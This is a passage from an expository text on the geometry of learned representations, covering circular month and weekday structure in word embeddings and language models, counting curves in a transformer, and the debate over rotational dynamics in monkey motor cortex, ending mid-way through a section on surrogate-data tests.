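Karkada and colleagues also solved the case of a sequence with two ends, such as the years of history. They assumed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance, which fits the actual counts for both months and years. The components are again sines and cosines, but their frequencies are not whole multiples of one another. If the sequence runs from −1 to 1 and similarity at distance d is e^(−d), the first component covers about 0.65 of a cycle from end to end, the second 1.05 and the third 1.56. Plotting the first two against each other gives a horseshoe, and the higher-frequency components add ripples to it.

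### Twelve months by hand

Take twelve months whose similarity is 0.6^d at a distance of d months, going the shorter way round. A month has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.6 with each neighbour, 0.36 with the months two steps away, and so on down to 0.047 with the month opposite. To find the eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave, multiply each similarity by the cosine of the angle between the months and add up:

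λ₁ = 1 + 2(0.6 × 0.866 + 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.216 × 0 − 0.130 × 0.5 − 0.078 × 0.866) − 0.047 = 2.09

The same sum for the twice-a-year wave gives λ₂ = 0.80. The twelve eigenvalues add up to 12. Centring removes the constant pattern, which has an eigenvalue of 3.81, and leaves a total variance of 8.19. The sine and cosine of the slowest wave account for 2 × 2.09/8.19, or 51%, of that variance.

| Components | Cycles per year | Share of variance |
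|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 51% |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | 12% |
| 7 and 8 | 4 | 8% |
| 9 and 10 | 5 | 7% |
| 11 | 6 | 3% |

A plot of the leading two components puts the months on a perfect circle, 30 degrees apart. In the next two, January and July fall on the same spot. A three-dimensional plot adds a height that rises and falls twice around the circle, like the rim of a saddle. The circle is the largest part of a loop that also bends in other dimensions, and nearly half of the variance lies outside the circle's plane.

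Real text comes close to this. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted months in a Wikipedia extract of 17 million words. A single curve relating similarity to distance accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs of months. Successive months were typically 31 degrees apart in the plane of the slowest wave (the theory gives 30) and 66 degrees apart in the plane of the next wave (the theory gives 60).

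### How well the prediction fits larger models

Karkada and colleagues compared their formulas with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal vectors of a large language model. Both showed the predicted loop of months and open curve of years. They also examined the 48 contiguous US states, which are unevenly spaced, so they had to calculate the components numerically. The leading components still varied slowly across the map in both the embeddings and the language model.

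The theory also explains why linear probes can read a date from a curve. A weighted sum of waves can imitate a straight line:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …) for x between −1 and 1

The first sine alone accounts for 61% of the variation in x, and the first three together account for 83%. A probe that receives the waves as input only has to find the weights that combine them. So Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could succeed even if no single direction in the model represented latitude or time.

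The proofs hold for word embedding models. For large language models, the only support is that the predicted geometry matches what is observed. These models can also use context to tell the month "May" from the verb, which fixed word vectors cannot do. "May" is usually a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of one of their plots of word embeddings. In a language model, when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

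Character counts need a somewhat different explanation, because they are not words and have no co-occurrences of their own. Gurnee and colleagues point out that 150 counts are too many for separate directions, while a single direction would leave neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. They took an ideal set of vectors, each similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest, and projected it into five dimensions with PCA, which produced a rippled curve. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest, and these points settled into ripples too.

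### Removing the months from each other's company

The circle comes from more than sentences that name two months, such as "from March to April". Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from a matrix for 25,000 words from Wikipedia, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. The dot products between the month vectors even came close to the deleted values.

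The circle survives because other words also follow the seasons. "Ski" turns up more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each seasonal word i has a favourite time of year t_i and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g peaks at zero and averages out over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over t makes the co-occurrence of any two of them a function of t_i − t_j alone. Translation symmetry then holds for the whole seasonal vocabulary, and the months inherit their positions from it.

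The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion changes at most 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. When there are many seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors therefore barely change. An embedding with one dimension per word could reproduce the deleted entries exactly, but a smaller one can represent only the dominant patterns, which restore the circle. In another test, a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

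### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the argument from shifts along a line or circle to other symmetries. They require the matrix to stay the same when some operation g moves all the words at once, so that M(gx, gy) = M(x, y). Such operations form a mathematical group, and the embeddings consist of that group's basic patterns. For shifts around a cycle, these patterns are the familiar waves.

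A less familiar test case is the 371 chorales of Johann Sebastian Bach. Musicians can transpose a chord, moving every note by the same interval, or invert it, which turns major chords into minor ones. If applying either operation to both chords in a pair leaves their co-occurrence unchanged, 19 numbers determine the entire co-occurrence matrix for the 24 major and minor chords. These 19 numbers captured 82% of the structure in the actual counts. The theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, a layout that contains the circle of fifths music students learn. The predicted and actual chord vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

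The other new case corrects Berdnikov and Liokumovich's finding that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found that the sphere was only the slowest-varying part of the pattern. In five of the seven models, the three components that give a position on the sphere came with blocks of five and seven components that vary faster across the sky, as rotational symmetry predicts. A researcher who looks only at the top three components would see a sphere, just as one who looks only at the top two for the months sees a circle.

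### Where the circle is

A phantom oscillation arises in the analysis, when PCA divides a smooth recording into waves. In a word embedding model, this division happens during training. The model has fewer dimensions than there are words, so its learned vectors keep the slow waves and drop the fastest. The slow waves place the months on a loop, which is there whether or not anyone runs PCA.

The loop is visible without PCA. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim averaged a model's activations for each of the seven weekdays and looked for the shortest closed tour through the seven averages, using distances in the full activation space. The shortest of the 360 possible tours was the one in calendar order for every ring they fitted.

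The model does have the circle, and the statistics of text explain why. A model would acquire a circle of months by learning which words go together, even if it never had to add months, so the circle is poor evidence that the model does calendar arithmetic by moving around it. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, yet when Engels and colleagues gave it questions of the form "two days from Monday is", it answered 8 of 49 correctly for weekdays and 10 of 144 for months, where guessing would give about 7 and 12.

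### Changing the month on the circle

Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions correctly. Meta's Llama 3 8B did about as well on the weekdays and missed only one month question. To test whether these models use the circle, Engels and colleagues took the activations at the word for the starting day, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a plane within these in which the seven days lie on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. If the later layers take the starting day from somewhere else, the answer should not change to match the new day.

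Setting the position on the circle did change the answer to match, and in the early layers it worked almost as well as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score, before conversion to probabilities, averaged 2.58 points above the old answer's. The figure was 2.01 when the plane came from the sparse autoencoder and only the circle within it was fitted to these prompts.

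The circle thus gives later layers the day the question starts from. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B reaches the answer by adding numbers rather than by turning around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

Their evidence comes from swapping activations between tasks. They found a small subspace that holds the result at the last word of the prompt, around layer 18 of 32. When they copied its contents from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. When they copied from month questions into sums, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. Month questions with the answer March produced 3 or 15 depending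 on the sum behind them, a difference that a position on a twelve-month circle could not capture.

A circle of months or days did not appear reliably at that last word until layers 22 to 25, after the model had added the numbers. Layer 18 instead had circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which represent a number's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10. Just 28 of the layer's units, about 0.2%, did most of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others left it at 86%.

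Both results can be true. The circle that Engels and colleagues altered is how the model stores the month it has read, so changing it changes the input to the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that require counting forwards, so other models may work differently. But their result is a clear case of a representation that affects the model's answers even though the model does the calculation elsewhere.

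### Moving between the days

Researchers disagree about whether the points between items on a curve mean anything. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted smooth curves through Llama-3.1-8B's average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They then moved the activation from one item to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours.

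Wurgaft and colleagues measured the difference by fitting a second curve through the answer probabilities that the model produces without interference, then adding up how far each path strayed from it. The totals for weekdays were 0.34 along the first curve and 0.93 along the line. For months, they were 0.36 and 1.09. On average over the four tasks, following the first curve kept the answers 2.8 times closer to natural ones than following the line did. The researchers conclude that the geometry of the activations shapes behaviour.

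They made these changes at layer 28, near the output. Gupta and colleagues repeated the path through the weekdays at layer 2 of the same model, before most of the computation. The output barely changed near each weekday and switched quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. The smooth change at layer 28 may therefore reflect only how directly late activations translate into word probabilities.

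Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that the gaps between days could represent. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

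Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days on the ring either. As prompts became less certain between two days, the activation moved from one of them towards the centre rather than around the ring. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shifted the activations for all seven days together, and when Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven clusters remained. These results concern days of the week, of which there are only seven, so a continuous property such as colour might well behave differently.

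### A curve the model calculates with

The counting study has the best evidence that a model computes with the shape of a curve. Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the subspace that contains the curve of character counts, and compared this with deleting a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the curve's subspace made Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed them elsewhere. They then took a prompt in which the current line was 42 characters long and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a similar deletion that had little effect on narrow lines but a growing effect as lines got wider. At a width of 150, it raised the error from 7.6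 to 22.5 characters.

These interventions resemble the one Engels and colleagues performed on weekdays. Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights that read the curve. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which lies on its own curve. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that match a token's vector against those of earlier tokens by taking dot products, make this comparison. If count and width were each represented by a single number, their product would grow with both, whether or not they matched. On a unit circle, the dot product of the points at angles a and b is cos(a − b), which is largest when the angles agree.

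In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and for the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The weights of one attention head rotate the curves for counts and widths so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, at a similarity close to 1. The head therefore responds most strongly just before the line is full. Other heads rotate the curves by different amounts, and together the heads give a finer estimate of the space left. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no alignment.

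This account led to a prediction that certain text would make the model miscount. Some of the heads involved also respond to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes, where it makes sense to restart the count. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same place, and most had a moderate effect. Many of the most disruptive ones also drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break.

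## Do rotations in motor cortex reveal how it computes?

Motor cortex is the part of the brain's surface most closely involved in voluntary movement. When a monkey reaches for a target, the activity of its motor cortex follows a curved path through activity space, and the path turns in the same direction whichever way the arm moves. Some neuroscientists think this rotation is the mechanism that generates the movement. Others think it shows little more than that some neurons fire before others. Both sides have analysed the same recordings, so it is possible to see where they disagree.

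### Tuning and dynamics

For decades researchers described a neuron in motor cortex by the movements that make it fire. A typical neuron fires most when the hand moves in one direction, its preferred direction, and less as the movement departs from it, roughly following a cosine. Adding up the preferred directions of many neurons, each weighted by how strongly the neuron fires, gives a good prediction of where the hand is going. On this view, the firing rate of neuron n is a function of movement parameters:

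r_n(t) = f_n(param₁(t), param₂(t), …)

Researchers never agreed on what the parameters were, with some favoring hand velocity and others target position or muscle force. Single neurons were also hard to fit into the scheme because their firing rates often rise and fall several times during one reach, and their preferences while the monkey waits to move are almost uncorrelated with their preferences during the movement.

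Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, argued for a different kind of equation:

d**r**/dt = f(**r**(t)) + **u**(t)

Here **r** lists the rates of all the neurons and **u** is input from outside. The current activity largely determines how it will change next. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) compares such a system to a pendulum, whose position and velocity at one moment determine its future swing unless someone pushes it. Plotting the pendulum's velocity against its position gives a closed loop. In motor cortex, preparing a reach would correspond to lifting the pendulum to a chosen height, and letting it go would produce the movement. Neurons would still seem tuned to movements, but only as a by-product of these dynamics.

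This view has spread widely since. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, to use the title of a 2025 review, describes it as permeating systems neuroscience.

### How jPCA finds a rotation

If motor cortex works like a pendulum, its activity should rotate. PCA isn't designed to find rotation, so Churchland and colleagues devised a method called jPCA to find it.

1. Average each neuron's firing over repeats of the same reach, which counts as one condition. Scale the neurons to similar ranges. Then subtract from each neuron, at each moment, its average over all conditions, so that only the differences between reaches remain.
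2. Apply PCA and keep six components. Each condition is now a path in six dimensions, with a point **x** every 10 milliseconds for 200 milliseconds.
3. Take the difference between successive points as the rate of change, **ẋ**.
4. Find the matrix **M** that best fits **ẋ** = **Mx** for all times and conditions, under the constraint that **M** is skew-symmetric. This means that each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal, or **M**ᵀ = −**M**. An unconstrained six-by-six matrix has 36 free entries and a skew-symmetric one has 15.
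5. Find the eigenvectors of **M**. The eigenvalues come in imaginary pairs, iω and −iω, and the two eigenvectors of a pair define a plane in which the fitted system turns at ω radians per second. The plane with the largest ω comes first.

The constraint leaves room for nothing except rotation. The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2**x**ᵀ**Mx**. Since **x**ᵀ**Mx** is a single number, transposing it changes nothing, so it equals **x**ᵀ**M**ᵀ**x**, which is −**x**ᵀ**Mx**. Only zero equals its own negative. The fitted point therefore keeps its distance from the origin and always moves at right angles to the line that joins it to the origin. In two dimensions, **M** has 0 and −ω in its top row and ω and 0 in its bottom row, and the solution is a circle:

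x₁ = R cos(ωt + φ), x₂ = R sin(ωt + φ)

The starting point sets the radius R and the phase φ, and ω is the same for every condition.

The procedure always returns a plane, even if the data hardly rotate, and the analyst orients the plane so that the net rotation is anticlockwise. Evidence of rotation therefore has to come from the quality of the fit. One measure compares the fit of the skew-symmetric matrix with the best fit that any matrix can achieve. Another is the angle between **x** and **ẋ**, which is 90 degrees for pure rotation and 0 for pure expansion.

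### The reaching experiments

Churchland and colleagues trained four monkeys to look at a target, wait for a cue and then reach. They analysed nine sets of recordings, with 27 to 108 kinds of reach in each. Some reaches were straight, and others curved clockwise or anticlockwise around barriers.

In every dataset, activity rotated in the same direction for all reaches. The first jPCA plane captured 28% of the variance on average, close to the 29% for the second and third principal components together, so the pattern jPCA found was not tiny. Two or three planes together captured 50 to 70%.

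The word "rotation" may suggest more turning than there was. For two monkeys, Churchland and colleagues report speeds of 8.8 to 13.5 radians per second, or 1.4 to 2.1 turns per second. At these speeds, activity completes 28% to 43% of a turn in the 200 milliseconds they analyzed. Over a longer period, the oscillation lasts one to one and a half cycles before dying away.

These two monkeys also reached quickly or slowly depending on the target's colour. For fast reaches, the rotation was slightly slower, at 8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one monkey and 12.2 against 13.5 in the other, and the circles were larger. If neurons encode the hand's velocity, their activity should unfold faster when the hand moves faster, so this result is hard to explain with a simple tuning model, whether or not rotations reveal how motor cortex computes.

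As controls, Churchland and colleagues ran jPCA on shuffled data and found no comparable rotations. They also simulated two populations of neurons. One was tuned to hand velocity and speed, and matched the real neurons in number, firing rate and noise. The other was tuned to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Neither simulated population showed consistent rotations, and neither did recordings from the monkeys' arm muscles. The angle between **x** and **ẋ** was usually near 90 degrees in motor cortex and only slightly above zero in the comparisons.

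Finally, Churchland and colleagues tested whether rotations could drive muscles. They found that the sum of two short oscillations, one fast and one slow, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. The two frequencies stayed the same for every reach, but the researchers fitted the size and phase of each oscillation, plus a constant offset, separately for each reach. That gave them five free parameters to match one smooth curve. The result shows that rotations in the cortex could drive the muscle, and they present it as a test of plausibility.

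### Rotations from neurons that fire in order

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, reanalyzed one of these data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They sorted the neurons by when their average activity peaked, which showed a wave running from the early neurons to the late ones. Sorting would produce such a wave in the average even if the peak times were random. The informative result is that roughly the same order held in individual conditions.

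A consistent firing order is enough to make the path of population activity turn. If the horizontal axis shows the activity of the early neurons and the vertical axis shows that of the late ones, the path first moves right, then curves upwards as the late neurons join in and the early ones fall silent, and finally returns to the origin. It turns anticlockwise in every condition where the early group leads. The derivative component that small time shifts produce in PCA is the same effect on a smaller scale.

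Lebedev and colleagues then simulated neurons that resembled motor cortex only in firing one after another. Each neuron fired a single bell-shaped burst one millisecond after the previous neuron, and the size of the burst was random for each neuron and condition. Running jPCA without subtracting the average over conditions produced circular trajectories, but not when all the neurons fired at once.

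With the usual subtraction, jPCA returned only noise for the simulated sequence. Lebedev and colleagues call this a technical failure caused by conditions that are too much alike, and they recovered the circles by starting the sequence 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions. But the subtraction had worked as Churchland and colleagues intended. It removed the sequence common to all the reaches and left random variation in burst size, which had no shared structure. The delay then introduced a systematic difference between the two halves of the conditions. With only two starting times, the subtraction also makes one group's average path the mirror image of the other's through the origin, so both must turn the same way. Lebedev and colleagues also obtained circles with three starting times, so their result doesn't depend entirely on this mirroring.

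They also used regression to find weights that turned the recorded activity into a circle or a figure of eight, and the weights worked on reaches left out of the fit. They argue that nobody would call the figure of eight a mechanism of the brain, so there is no reason to call the circle one. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the regression depends on the time course that all the reaches share, which jPCA subtracts. After that subtraction, any weighted sum of the neurons' activity averages zero over the conditions, so no set of weights could produce the same circle for every reach.

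Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, strengthen the case for this idea. In a travelling wave, the correlation between two neurons depends on how far apart they are in the firing order. This is translation symmetry again, with neurons in place of moments or months, and it makes the principal components sine waves. Their model also scales the activity of all neurons by a single factor that differs between conditions. Subtracting the average across conditions then leaves each condition with a scaled copy of the same loop, flipped through the origin if the condition was weaker than average. The flip doesn't change the direction of rotation, so the rotations remain after the subtraction.

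The reason jPCA responds to a wave is visible in its formula. Write **C** for the sum of **xx**ᵀ over all times and conditions, and **K** for the sum of **ẋx**ᵀ. The best skew-symmetric matrix satisfies

**MC** + **CM** = **K** − **K**ᵀ

The entry for components i and j on the right is the sum of ẋ_i x_j − x_i ẋ_j, which is, up to sign, twice the area that the path sweeps out around the origin in the plane of those two components. If all neurons rise and fall together, the path goes out and back along one line and sweeps out no area, but it does sweep out area if some neurons lead and others follow. The sum is the same whether the lead comes from connections between the neurons, from a common input that reaches some of them later, or from a chain of processing stages. Lebedev and colleagues remark that jPCA would find rotations even in data pooled from different monkeys, whose neurons don't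 form a circuit.

Kuzmina and colleagues compared 59 recordings from five sources on a measure based on **K**. They found wave patterns in all five sources, and most of the recordings that earlier work had described as rotating scored high on the measure. The choice of smoothing strongly affected the results. In one data set from somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the position of the body, whether rotations appeared at all depended on whether the smoothing window was 10 or 20 milliseconds wide.

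### The reply, and what the critics concede

Vyas and colleagues answer that sequences produce rotations unlike those in real data, and that sequences don't describe how real neurons fire. Many neurons in motor cortex have several peaks of activity during a reach, or peak at different times in different reaches. In a sequence model, each neuron fires only one burst, always at the same place in the order.

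They also point to places where rotations are missing. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, recorded from the supplementary motor area, which is upstream of motor cortex. Its neurons also have complex responses during reaching, but neither their population activity nor the activity of the muscles downstream rotates. Complex responses therefore don't necessarily produce rotations. Vyas and colleagues cite a surrogate-data test of motor cortex as further support.

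Kuzmina and colleagues, with Lebedev as the senior author, come closest to a direct answer. They accept that modelling each neuron's activity as a single bell-shaped burst leaves out neurons with several peaks, and that sorting neurons by their average peak hides how much each one varies between reaches. They also say that a travelling wave is sufficient for rotations but not necessary. They defend the narrower claim that the wave describes a pattern in the data, as jPCA does, and that neither description is a theory of how motor cortex produces movement. On their account, rotations disappear in some tasks because the firing order changes from one condition to the next.

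The two sides disagree less than the tone of their papers suggests. The critics are right that a jPCA plot can't establish a pendulum-like circuit, and the defenders are right that a fixed sequence describes the neurons poorly. Deciding between mechanisms requires a measurement whose result would depend on which one is at work.

### Tests that separate some of the mechanisms

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, noticed a gap in the original controls. Real neurons lead or lag the hand's movement by different amounts, with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds, but the simulated tuned neurons all had the same delay. Michaels and colleagues simulated 200 neurons with varied delays for reaches in 13 directions:

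r_n(c, t) = ½[1 + cos(θ_c − θ_n)] g(t − τ_n)

where θ_c is the direction of the reach, θ_n is the neuron's preferred direction, τ_n is its delay and g is a bell-shaped burst. These neurons rotated. The skew-symmetric fit was 79% as good as the best unconstrained fit, compared with 77% for recordings from motor cortex. So the failure of the original tuning models to rotate was due to their uniform delays and can't be held against tuning in general.

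Michaels and colleagues devised a test to tell the two apart. For each neuron, they shuffled the condition labels, so a neuron's response to a leftward reach might be labeled as its response to an upward one. This breaks any relation that depends on what all the neurons do in the same reach. They then kept only the swaps that brought the covariances between neurons closer to their original values, and continued until the covariances were 95% similar to the originals. Then they ran jPCA again. In a pendulum-like system, the whole population shares one phase and radius for each reach, so mixing up the reaches should damage the rotation. In the tuning model, the rotation comes from the delays, which shuffling doesn't change, so the rotation should survive.

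| Data | Chance of an equally good rotation after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Tuned neurons with varied delays | 0.71 |
| Neurons with varied delays, tuned to several movement parameters | 0.09 |
| Neurons built from two shared oscillations | below 0.001 |
| Recordings from motor cortex | below 0.001 |
| Network trained to produce reaches | below 0.001 |

Motor cortex thus resembles the oscillations in this test. Lebedev and colleagues object that some shuffles may make the data unsuitable for jPCA, but jPCA still found the tuning model's rotations after the same procedure, which weighs against this objection. Michaels and colleagues note that a dynamical system would fail the test if it started every reach at the same phase. They also found that a significant result generally requires more than 30 neurons and more than 8 conditions, which some published experiments don't have.

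In *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) looked for a difference that doesn't involve rotation. They treated a recording as a three-dimensional block of numbers, with one dimension each for neurons, conditions and times. One can rebuild the block by mixing a few template neurons, each with a response to every condition, or a few template conditions, each with a response from every neuron. They compared how well the two methods work with the same number of templates.

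In general, outside variables limit the variety of activity across neurons, while a fixed rule for how activity evolves limits the variety across conditions, such as different reaches. Suppose every neuron follows the speed of the hand, scaled up or down, and that speed has a different time course in each reach. Within a reach, every neuron's activity is then a scaled copy of one time course, but that time course changes from reach to reach. Now suppose two neurons follow a rotation, A_c cos ωt and A_c sin ωt, and only the size A_c differs between reaches. Each neuron's activity is then a scaled copy of the same time course in every reach, but the two neurons have different time courses.

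Three data sets from visual cortex, where a stimulus drives the neurons, were simplest across neurons, while four from motor cortex were simplest across conditions. Among existing models of motor cortex, only those with strong internal dynamics matched the motor recordings, while those based on tuning resembled the visual cortex data.

This result rules out less than it may seem to, because the delayed neurons of Michaels and colleagues would also be simplest across conditions. Expanding the cosine in their formula gives a constant term, a term proportional to cos θ_c and a term proportional to sin θ_c. Three template conditions therefore reproduce every reach exactly, while neurons with different delays need many more templates. This works only because all the simulated reaches have the same time course, unlike the varied and curved reaches that real monkeys made. Still, both tests are needed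 to make a good case against tuning, with or without delays.

### Where the rotation comes from

Present activity in motor cortex may predict future activity even if the rule linking them does not lie in the connections within motor cortex. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received joint angles, joint speeds and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. One task was to reach for a target, and another was to hold the arm in place and correct for a sudden push.

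Some of the networks had recurrent connections that let units in a layer influence one another from one moment to the next. Others had none, so signals could flow only from the senses to the muscles. Both kinds learned the tasks, and the activity in both rotated. Kalidindi and colleagues also ran jPCA on recordings from monkeys performing the same push task.

| Source of the activity, push task | Share of change that rotation explains | Share that any linear rule explains |
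|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 55% | 83% |
| Network without them | 43% | 54% |
| Motor cortex | 41% | 50% |
| Somatosensory and parietal cortex | 49% | 56% |
| Joint angles and speeds | 38–54% | 45–64% |
| Muscles | 2–9% | 7–19% |

A joint's position and speed, plotted against each other, trace a rotation, as a pendulum's do, because speed changes before position after a push. The lag is similar for every direction of movement. A network that only passes these signals along will show the same rotation. Kalidindi and colleagues tested this by having the arm follow a target moving at constant speed, which disrupts the usual relation between speed and position. Rotation then explained only 13% of the change in the networks' activity.

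Even without recurrent connections, the network is part of a dynamical system, because its commands move the arm and the arm's movement comes back as input. Churchland and colleagues had left open the possibility of such a loop through the body, as well as loops through the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain.

Feedback from the arm can't fully explain motor cortex activity during reaching, however. This activity begins to change about 150 milliseconds before the hand moves, and the original analysis covered only the 200 milliseconds starting just before that change. Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks this early activity and that they can't rule out a source within motor cortex. Input from other brain areas could also produce the early activity. Vyas and colleagues mention an experiment in which skilled movement required continuous input from the thalamus, a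 relay deep in the brain.

*Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) compares grasping with reaching. Monkeys kept their arms still while a robot brought objects towards one hand. As the hand took on the shape of the object, individual neurons in motor cortex responded in a variety of ways, as they do in reaching. But rotations were weak or absent, and linear rules of any kind predicted the changes in activity much less well than they did for reaching.

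Since linear rules may be too simple for the hand, Suresh and colleagues also used LFADS, a neural network that infers a dynamical system from recordings, which can be nonlinear and high-dimensional, and uses it to clean up noisy firing rates. With LFADS, a decoder recovered 93% of the arm's movement during reaching, up from 57% without it, but decoding of grasping improved little.

Their last check was for tangling, which is high when nearly identical states of activity are followed by different ones. A system whose current state determines its next one should have little tangling. During reaching, activity in motor cortex was much less tangled than the movement of the arm. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as the movement of the hand, and about as tangled as activity in somatosensory cortex, which mainly responds to input.

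The grasping results are evidence against the claim that jPCA finds rotations in any recording of motor cortex, and against the idea that motor cortex generally produces movement through rotation. Suresh and colleagues leave open the possibility that grasping involves dynamics, because stronger input could push activity off its course, or the dynamics could need more dimensions than their samples of 50 to 60 neurons per monkey can resolve.

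There is good evidence that neural activity during reaching follows a rule that the whole population shares and simple tuning doesn't explain. We don't yet know whether the rule depends on connections within motor cortex, input from elsewhere or loops through the body, and the rotations don't help settle the question.

### Artificial networks with a known mechanism

Kalidindi and colleagues studied two kinds of network, one of which had no connections that could sustain a rotation. An analyst who saw only the networks' jPCA planes might still conclude that both kinds contained an oscillator.

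A network trained by Michaels and colleagues illustrates the opposite mistake. It had recurrent connections and no preferred directions built in. Yet a standard model of velocity tuning, fitted to each unit, explained 63% of the variance on average, and adding up the units' preferred directions recovered the path of the reach. A probe of the kind used in AI research would have succeeded in reading out hand velocity. But the units' preferences changed quickly during the movement, and the tuning model missed much of their activity. The network had learned to turn a constant signal about the target into a changing movement, and the successful readout did not show how it did this.

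If a language model's activations followed a turning path as it wrote, similar explanations would be possible. The order of topics in the text could produce the turning, much as the moving joints did in the arm. So could attention to earlier tokens, which carries information forward. Feedback from the model's own output could also produce it, since each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. These explanations are easier to separate in a model than in a monkey. A researcher can block attention to earlier tokens and see whether the path still turns when each token is processed alone. The researcher can also give the model a text by another writer. If the path turns there too, the model can produce the turning without feedback from its own output.

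## Is the pattern more than simpler facts about the data imply?

In every recording of many neurons, activity changes smoothly over time, some neurons rise and fall together, and similar stimuli or movements evoke similar responses. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, asked whether the patterns that researchers report in populations are more than by-products of these simple properties. To test this, they made surrogate data that share the properties but are otherwise random, and ran the original analysis on both the surrogates and the recording. If the surrogates show the pattern as strongly as the recording does, the simple properties are enough to explain it.

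### Why ordinary shuffling misleads

Researchers have long tested patterns by shuffling the data. They might shuffle the condition labels of each neuron separately, repeat the analysis on many shuffled versions, and report the proportion that show the pattern at least as strongly as the real data, which is the P value. Most readers take a small P value as evidence of a discovery.

Elsayed and Cunningham used a simulation to show how a comparison with shuffled data can mislead. Their simulated population had only the plain features, and they looked for a readout, meaning a weighted sum of the neurons' activity that tracks the stimulus. The readout captured 99% of the variance, compared with 61% in shuffled data. That gave a P value below 0.001, which would have passed as a finding. Against surrogates that matched the plain features, P was 0.34.

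The same problem arises in the toy recording of neurons A and B. Suppose it had 500 time bins instead of five. Shuffling neuron B's bins would reduce the correlation from 0.6 to near zero, almost always between -0.1 and 0.1. The leading component would then rarely explain more than 55% of the variance, compared with 80% before shuffling. The P value would be tiny, but it would only show that the two neurons are correlated, which the researcher already knew. Surrogates with the same correlation as the original data would also give about 80%.

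A shuffle tests the hypothesis that the neurons are independent of one another. Nobody believes that about neurons in the same piece of cortex, so rejecting it is little evidence for any particular pattern.

### What the surrogates preserve

A recording of several conditions is a three-dimensional block of numbers x(t, n, c), one for each time t, neuron n and condition c. After subtracting the means, we can summarise it by three covariance matrices (up to constant factors):

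S_T(t, t′) = Σ x(t, n, c) x(t′, n, c), summed over neurons and conditions

S_N(n, n′) = Σ x(t, n, c) x(t, n′, c), summed over times and conditions

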